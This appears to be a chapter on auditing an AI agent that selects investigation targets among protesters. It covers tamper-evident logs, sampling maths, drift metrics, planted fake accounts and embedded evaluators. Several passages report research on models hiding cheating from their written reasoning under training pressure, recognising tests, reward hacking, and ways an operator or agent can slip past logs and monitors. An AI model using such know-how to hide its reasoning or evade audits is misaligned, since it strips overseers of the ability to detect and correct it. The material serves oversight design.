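If, as Jill Fields alleges, officials ordered the FBI to investigate people solely because they protested, the order broke the FBI's own rules, and an agent trained to follow those rules should have refused it. But if the officials had added that the protests might turn violent, an agent whose only standard is the law would have had little legal ground for refusing to open an assessment.

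The law may also work poorly for software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI systems. An officer who reads one protester's public page does little harm, and few laws forbid it, but the same laws would let an agent read 20,000 pages. Applying the "solely" clause requires knowing why somebody opened a case, and an agent that receives only the final order may not have that information.

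### New threats and new categories

Narrow criteria will miss some threats, and it is hard to say how many. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that studies of permission systems almost never report how often the systems wrongly refuse permission. The nearest figure for investigations comes from the General Accounting Office's 1976 audit, in which requiring hard evidence would have missed 43 percent of the people the FBI identified. The substation specification is close to that standard. An agency that tests the specification on closed cases should count how many plotters would have been missed, as well as how many protesters would have been spared investigation.

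The specification covers some new threats because it names the harm rather than the method. "Damage a substation" includes shooting at it as well as setting fire to it. The phrase does not cover threats against the grid company's engineers, so someone has to add a category if the agent starts to see such threats.

The agent can propose a new category, but it should give the named official evidence as well as a plausible argument. The proposal should describe conduct, quote the posts that prompted it with names hidden, and state how many accounts the agent would have opened under the new category in the past month. It should also include a random sample of the posts that would have led the agent to open those accounts. A category like "people who threaten the company's staff" might lead the agent to open a dozen accounts, while "opponents of grid expansion" would lead it to open 20,000, which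 should make even a tired official stop before approving it.

When there is no time for a second signature, the official could open a category alone for 48 hours, after which it lapses unless the outside approver signs. The surveillance court's emergency exception for the NSA in 2009 worked similarly.

### Operators who write broad criteria

None of this restrains an operator who wants the protesters investigated. The operator can write "opponents of the power line" in the field for conduct, and the checking program will enforce that like any other criterion. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers he surveyed assumes that the person writing the policy is honest.

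Approval by an outside body, such as a court, would help. The checking program could reject any specification that lacks that body's digital signature, which would prevent the operator from quietly changing a field. But an approver can be misled, as the surveillance court was about the NSA's alert list. The approver therefore needs to test the running system, which takes staff and technical skill that courts often lack. An approver may also be too accommodating. In 2003 a federal judge relaxed New York's rules on political investigations at the police department's request.

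The operator could also be required to publish its categories. It can keep the search phrases secret, because plotters could avoid them. But it reveals little by publishing the conduct it looks for and the facts that are never grounds for targeting on their own. Members of the movement would then learn whether opposing the power line makes them a target, and could object. Publication works only if someone with the power to change the categories responds to the objections. President Trump published the "common threads" in NSPM-7, and civil-liberties groups across the political spectrum could denounce them but not remove them. An agency may also publish one list and keep another, as the FBI did with its indexes.

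Legal limits, such as Canada's statutory exclusion for lawful protest, are harder for an operator to change, but statutes also have gaps. The Canadian exclusion does not cover protest carried out "in conjunction with" a listed threat. The FBI's filtering tool escaped the rules on queries as long as the FBI did not call its use a query. People can also rarely go to court over investigations they don't know about.

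An operator can also leave the approved system in place and run a second agent outside it. If the data belongs to another organization, such as a telephone company, that organization can demand signed permission before it answers, but public posts have no such gatekeeper. An agency that has copied a million accounts to its own computers can search them with an open-weight model, and no outside approver will know unless an employee reports it.

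## Auditing an agent's targeting decisions

A checking program can stop an account from being opened without a qualifying post, but it cannot detect whether the agent mistook a joke for a threat or a supervisor approved the step too easily, so somebody has to review the decisions afterwards. Auditors who studied the FBI in the 1970s had to rely on case summaries that FBI agents wrote for them. An auditor of an investigative agent could have a record of every decision, made as it happened, if the operator sets up the log before the agent starts work.

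### What each entry needs

In the substation case, the entry for the plotter who asked for two people and fuel might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Account code 48213 | How often the agent has searched for this person |
| Criterion invoked | "Asks for help with damaging a substation" | Whether the specification contains this criterion |
| Evidence relied on | The quoted post, with a saved copy of the thread | Whether the post means what the agent took it to mean |
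| Search run | The exact request, and the number of posts that came back | Whether the agent read more than it asked for |
| Alternatives rejected | Two other accounts in the thread; asking a supervisor first | Whether the agent treated similar people alike |
| Versions | Specification 3.2 and the exact model in use | Whether this rule was in force that day |

The log should include the accounts the agent rejected, though operators may be tempted to leave them out. Suppose three people in a thread write much the same angry sentence, and the agent opens only the account of the woman whose profile shows the movement's banner. Her entry looks reasonable by itself, and an auditor can see the unfairness only by comparing it with the entries for the other two. Records of rejected accounts also let an auditor estimate how many plotters the agent missed. If one line of code filters thousands of accounts,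 the log has to contain that line and the result for each account.

The checking program should write the log entry before the database returns anything. The agent supplies its criterion and reasons, and the program records the search. If the agent wrote the whole entry, the auditor would have only the agent's account of its conduct.

A log like this is also a list of people an agency has looked at, including protesters. The operator should store codes instead of names, and a separate body should hold the key that links the codes to the names.

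### Logs that nobody can edit unnoticed

An official who regrets a decision may want to change the record. A *tamper-evident log* does not prevent this, but it makes the change visible. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. The log works as follows:

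1. The program writes entry 1 and calculates its fingerprint, h₁.
2. It calculates the next fingerprint from entry 2 and h₁ together, and continues in this way, so that hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁).
3. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to bodies outside the agency, such as a court and an outside auditor.
4. The auditor later recalculates the chain from the stored entries and compares the results with the fingerprints received at the time.

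If somebody alters entry 4,000 in the agent's log, its fingerprint and every later one change. Without copies of the fingerprints held outside the operator's control, the operator could then recalculate the whole chain undetected. An official can still falsify an entry before the next fingerprint is sent out, so sending one every hour is better than sending one every month.

An auditor cannot use the chain to detect a search that was never logged. The NSA had a second automated tool that searched call records with unapproved numbers, and the FBI did not count selections in its filter as queries. If the substation agent has a maintenance account that reads the database directly, an auditor could check every entry in an intact log and still miss every search made through that account. All access to the data, including access for repairs, testing and bulk export, therefore has to go through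 the program that writes the log.

An auditor can test this by comparing the total in the log with the database's own count of the records it releases. The two should match. The auditor can also ask a technician to try to open a test account by any other means.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose the agent has made 10,000 decisions, of which 100 break the criteria. A decision drawn at random then has a 99 percent chance of meeting them. If an auditor draws 300 at random, the chance that all of them meet the criteria is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 percent, so the sample contains at least one violation about 95 percent of the time.

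If all 100 violations lie among 500 decisions that touch protected activity, one in five decisions in that group is a violation. A random sample of 14 from the group would then miss every violation only about 4 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 from all decisions performs about as well because it contains only about 15 from the group, and the other 285 cannot include any of the violations. At ten minutes per decision, checking 14 takes less than two and a half hours, while checking 300 takes 50.

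This saving depends on who decides which cases belong to the sensitive group. If the agent decides, and it misreads "we will stop this line whatever it takes" as a threat, it will record the case as a threat rather than a protest. The same mistake then causes the violation and removes the case from the sensitive group. If 90 of the 100 violations are removed this way, the group shrinks to 410 decisions with 10 violations.

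| Group the auditor samples | Violations in the group | Sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 100 | 300 | 95% |
| The 500 that touch protected activity | 100 | 14 | 96% |
| The 410 that the agent labels sensitive | 10 | 14 | 30% |
| The 400 left if the agent mislabels every violation | 0 | Any size | 0% |
| 2,000 that an outside body labels generously | 100 | 58 | 95% |

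One remedy, suggested by the last row, is to have an outside body label the decisions from the saved posts, without seeing the agent's reasons, and include every doubtful case. Even if it labels four times too many, the auditor has to check only 58 decisions. The extra checking takes a few hours, but it reduces the risk that too few labels will hide every case the audit is meant to find. The auditor should also keep a random sample of all decisions, in case the outside body consistently misses some kinds of case. The FBI has a milder form of the same problem, since it uses its employees' reports of their own violations to help choose what to audit.

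Finding one violation is much easier than measuring how many there are. If three of the 300 sampled decisions are bad, the full 10,000 could reasonably include anywhere from about 20 to 290 bad decisions. But if the log is searchable, an auditor who finds one bad decision can retrieve every other decision that cited the same criterion or phrase, and find related violations directly instead of relying on the estimate.

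Auditors will need larger samples to catch bad decisions as agents improve. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the substation agent made 10 bad decisions instead of 100 in a total of 10,000, a random sample of 300 would have a 26 percent chance of catching at least one, and the auditor would need a sample of about 2,600 for a 95 percent chance. The auditor should also draw the sample only after the entries are sealed, so that neither the agent nor the operator can know in advance which decisions will be checked.

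### Measuring drift over time

A sample tests decisions against the criteria one by one. Drift can escape this test if each decision is arguable and only the direction is wrong. The log makes it possible to follow the direction. Here are invented figures for a substation agent that opens 100 accounts a month:

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 6 | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with no predicate beyond association | 0 | 9 | None under this specification |
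| Subjects engaged in protected activity | 12 | 31 | The plotters joined the movement, or there was a large march |
| Average steps from the first targets | 0.4 | 1.7 | The agent uncovered a real cell one member at a time |
| Category names that the specification lacks | 0 | 4 | The agent used new words for the same conduct |
| Subjects with two qualifying facts who went on to human investigators | 6 of 20 | 5 of 10 | Chance |
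| Subjects with one qualifying fact who went on to human investigators | 3 of 80 | 1 of 81 | Plotters became scarcer |

An official needs to compare each month with the first. The share of subjects engaged in protected activity rose by about four percentage points a month. With only 100 subjects, chance can easily produce a change of that size, so an official who compared each month with the one before would see nothing unusual. The total rise, from 12 to 31 percent, is much too large to be chance.

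Distance also needs a fixed starting point. If the agent treats each new subject as a fresh target, everyone it adds will appear to be zero or one step away. If it measures from the original plotters, a friend of a friend of a plotter stays two steps away, even if officials have since approved targeting the person in between.

New category names are probably the earliest sign that an agent is targeting people outside its authorized criteria, because an agent or official needs a name for a group before investigating many of its members. The FBI was using the term "rabble rouser" before it had added most of the names to its Rabble Rouser Index. Software can list every noun phrase in the agent's predicates that is missing from the specification, and a person can read the list in a few minutes.

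Yield by strength of evidence takes longer to interpret because human investigators may need months to decide whether a subject matters. In the table, subjects with two facts remained worth pursuing, while those with one fact or none made up a growing share of the work. An operator that looked only at the total would see useful subjects fall from nine to six and might wrongly conclude that the agent should search more widely.

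Counting people engaged in protected activity is awkward because somebody has to record who protests. The outside auditor can do this for a sample, report the number and delete the labels, which the agency should never hold.

### Planting protesters who do not exist

Auditors can also test the agent while it works by adding fictional people to the data. In the substation case, they might add 25 invented protesters a week to the agency's copy of the public accounts. These people march, complain about the grid company and exaggerate, but never write anything that counts under the specification. If the agent tries to open one of their accounts, it has violated the criteria, even if the checking program stops it.

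The advantage of this method is that nobody has to interpret the result. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applied it to coding agents that satisfy a task's checks while violating its purpose. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting this, so Efroni built detectable shortcuts into the tasks to let software identify automatically whether an agent had taken one.

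Two other features of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues would also be useful in planted cases. The test environment did not announce when an agent had completed its task or stop the run, so the researchers could see what the agent did next. An investigative agent that has found its plotter may likewise go on to look at his friends. For work on files, software compared the final files with the originals, so the result did not depend on the agent's account of what it had done.

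Auditors should make some of the fictional accounts they plant plotters, because otherwise an agent that never opens an investigation would pass the audit. They should put the accounts in the agency's copy rather than on a public website, where real people might befriend them or act on their posts.

However, an agent may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its models increasingly reasoned about feedback and oversight mechanisms independently of the task's story, and calls this "metagaming". This reasoning is not harmful in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring, and it may stop appearing legibly in the model's output. Joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

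Invented accounts often post at regular times, have few old friends and never change the subject, so an agent that reads a million real accounts may recognize them as fake. Auditors can make them more convincing by copying the structure of real accounts and writing new text. They can also compare how the agent treats planted and real accounts. If it opens investigations into none of 300 planted protesters, but the random sample shows that it wrongly investigates 2 percent of real protesters, the auditors should suspect that it can distinguish planted accounts from real ones.

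### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor who reads it may learn why the agent opened an account, which the search record does not show. The study *CoT Monitoring* used a second model to read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could catch far more cheating than watching actions and outputs alone, and GPT-4o was effective as the reader despite being weaker than o3-mini.

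An operator who finds a bad reason in the log will want to train the agent not to use it. Suppose the agent writes, "She is at every march, so she probably knows who is planning this," and the operator penalizes such sentences in the next round of training. The sentences disappear, but the agent may still treat marching as suspicious.

Google had evidence by October 2026 that this conclusion can be wrong. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

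If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention in its reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run. So an operator that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should not penalize what the agent writes in it.

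Leaving an agent's reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that penalized open models for writing too differently from the original model. The penalty did not single out talk of cheating, but the model still learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

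Models also differ in how far they can control their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Other models may do part of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

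The agent's written reasoning is therefore better evidence of improper targeting than of proper targeting. If the agent writes that it opened an account because a woman takes part in marches, the auditor has good grounds to believe it, but an innocent reason tells the auditor little.

Replaying a decision gives better evidence than the agent's written reasons. The auditor reruns the decision on the same input with one protected fact changed, for example replacing "see you at the march" with "see you at the match". Because a model's output varies between runs, the auditor runs each version 20 times. If the agent requests to open the account in 15 runs with "march" and 4 with "match", the mention of the march influenced its decision, even if its written reasons don't include it. A replay requires the saved posts and the same version of the model, so an operator that rents a commercial model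 needs a contract that keeps old versions available.

### Who should do the auditing

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Complete and daily | Low, since they answer to the officials who set the mission | None without permission |
| Inspector general | Broad, but usually after the event | Separate from the officials under review, though in the same government | Public reports, without secret material |
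| Court | What the government submits, unless the court orders more | High | Opinions, which may stay secret for months or years |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Daily, within an agreement | A separate organization, but the host grants the access | Its own conclusions, though the host may remove evidence |

Only a court can order an operator to stop. But the surveillance court believed false statements about the NSA's alert list for more than two years because it had no staff of its own examining the system. Auditors who work for a legislature can have trouble publishing their findings. For example, GAO marked its January 2026 audit of the FBI "For Official Use Only".

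Embedded evaluators are new in AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, would get employee-like access. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators with expertise and no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

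In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore learned how much was withheld, which is more than most secret audits tell them, but they could not check the withheld evidence themselves.

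Redactions need not be so extensive. Earlier in the year, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. METR itself disclosed the social ties. Its frankness about the redactions is some evidence that it can embarrass Anthropic, but the point about withdrawal is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive has compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, because they are there by law.

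OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's stay is six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

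Embedded evaluators study the risks of a company's own models, not a police force's choice of suspects, but their main argument for working inside the company applies to both. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. Similarly, an agency that tests its agent only before buying it will not learn what the agent does six months later, when the case file is crowded and the supervisor is impatient.

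The best arrangement for the substation agent would probably combine two of these auditors. Embedded evaluators would read the log every day under a statute that the agency cannot revoke and report to a court that can suspend the agent. The agency could redact names and search phrases from the published version, but should not be able to redact the number of people investigated, the drift measures or the evaluators' statement of what it removed.

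### AI systems as auditors

Human auditors can read a few hundred decisions, while a second AI system could read all 10,000. GPT-4o's success in reading o3-mini's reasoning suggests that this second system need not be as capable as the agent. But both systems might make the same mistake.

Suppose an agent commits 100 targeting violations, each based on a post it misread, and an AI auditor catches 80 percent of the violations it can recognize. If the auditor's errors are independent of the agent's, it catches 80 and leaves 20. A second auditor, independent of both, would leave only 4. Now suppose the agent and the auditor are versions of one model, and both mistake slogans for threats in 50 of the posts. The auditor misses those 50 and catches 40 of the others, which leaves 60, and adding more auditors of the same kind could never reduce the total below 50.

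An operator should choose an auditor from a different developer than the agent's, show it the post before the agent's reasons, and prevent the two from communicating. They may still make the same mistakes, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

The AI auditor's reports don't show the errors it shares with the agent, so people have to look for them among the decisions it approved. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are violations and the auditor rejects only 40 of them, the other 60 are among the 9,960 decisions it approved. A person who checks 300 of those approved decisions at random has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one violation. People can also add known violations to the auditor's queue and count how many it rejects. If it catches every crude violation but none of the angry slogans, it is making the same mistake as the agent.

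### What a finding should trigger

An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on its findings. When Justice Department reviewers found FBI assessments without an authorized purpose, they told the field office to close any that were still open and to decide whether to destroy the information. But according to GAO, FBI headquarters did not track such recommendations until 2025 and had still not decided which office would be permanently responsible for them. The specification should set the consequences of audit findings in advance, with a named official and a deadline for each.

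The scope of a suspension should match the finding. If the agent misreads one phrase, the checking program can block that phrase at once while the rest of the search continues. If the agent tries to open a planted protester's account, or if the log does not match the database's count, the whole agent should stop, because nobody yet knows how far the fault extends. Real plotters may go unnoticed during a suspension, so human investigators should take over the open level 3 files the same day.

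Deletion has to cover every place the information went, including the files of contacts whom the agent reached through the wrongly targeted person, the copies sent to other agencies, and the agent's own notes. A new agent that inherits those notes may continue the old one's investigation.

Deletion can also destroy the proof that a violation occurred, as the FBI's "Do Not File" procedure did for burglaries. To prevent this, the log can hold only a cryptographic fingerprint of the personal material, computed with a random number so that nobody can guess the content. The posts themselves are stored elsewhere, encrypted under a separate key for each person. When the operator destroys the key, the posts become unreadable, but the log entry still shows that the agent opened an account without a predicate on a certain date. If the person might sue, the court can keep the key until the case ends.

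*Notice* means telling people that the agency wrongly investigated them. Without it, they can hardly complain or go to court. The usual objection is that notice could alert suspects. This objection is weak for a protester with no connection to a plot, but serious for a plotter's cousin, who might tell the plotter about the letter. A court could let the agency delay notice for 90 days at a time while an investigation is active. The agency should state in the letter what the agent read, which rule the agent broke and what the agency has deleted, because a vague letter from an intelligence unit could frighten people away from future marches.

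Narrowing the criteria is the right remedy only if their wording caused the mistake. If the agent misread a clear rule, it needs correction or replacement. If a supervisor approved 200 weak requests, the supervisor should review fewer requests or be reassigned. If the order came from the operator, the evaluators should take it to the court. When the wording is at fault, the named official can revise it and rerun the saved decisions under the new version. The agent should stay suspended until the rerun shows that it would leave the protesters' accounts unopened and still find the plotters it caught before.
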